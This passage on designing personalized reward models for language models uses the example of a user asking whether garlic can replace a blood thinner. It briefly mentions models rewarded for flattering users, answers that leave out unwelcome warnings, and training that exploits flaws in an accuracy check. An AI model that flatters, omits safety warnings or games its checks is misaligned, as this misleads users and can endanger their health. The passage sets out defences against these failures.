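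Ines's preferences have no bearing on whether garlic can replace a blood thinner. They can reasonably affect an answer's length, tone and order, but not its factual accuracy or whether it puts someone in danger. One way to enforce this is to split the reward into a shared term s, which never sees the description, and a personal term p:

r(x, y | z) = s(x, y) + p(x, y | z), with −b ≤ p ≤ b.

The personal term can then change the gap between two answers by at most 2b. If b = 1 and the accurate answer leads by 3 points on the shared term, it stays at least 1 point ahead for any description. If it leads by only 1.5 points, a description could still reverse the order.

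The shared term should come from checks of accuracy and safety, because a pooled model trained on votes may itself reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when Chatbot Arena users compared answers to false moral or interpersonal claims, they preferred the more validating answer more often than the less validating one, by a margin of 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, the margin was −2.3 points.

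Reserving part of a rubric for accuracy gives weaker protection against false answers. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 40% and personal criteria have 60%. A false answer that scores 2 for accuracy and 9 for personal fit gets 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.2, which beats the 6.0 for an accurate answer that scores 9 and 4.

A fixed rule avoids this trade-off. The system first rejects every answer that fails an accuracy or safety check, then uses the personalized score to rank the rest, so a high personalized score can't make up for a failed check. In reinforcement learning, the system can give every rejected answer the same low reward. The check can still make mistakes, and training may produce answers that exploit them.

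Some facts in a description matter for safety. If Ines's father takes a blood thinner, advice harmless for someone else may be dangerous for him. A sensible default is to let such facts make the safety check stricter, but never let a preference make it more lenient. For example, "Skip the warnings" could shorten a routine caution but couldn't get a dangerous dose approved.

An answer can also pass a check for false statements by leaving out whatever the user doesn't want to hear. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for omissions by collecting a model's answers to the same question for many personas, then comparing one persona's answer with the full set to see which alternatives it lacks. A developer could use such a set to list what every answer to a medical question must include, such as a warning not to stop taking a medicine without asking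 a doctor. The edit test can then check whether the limit holds. If "trusts herbal remedies" is changed to "distrusts herbal remedies", the answer with the warning should score higher under both descriptions.
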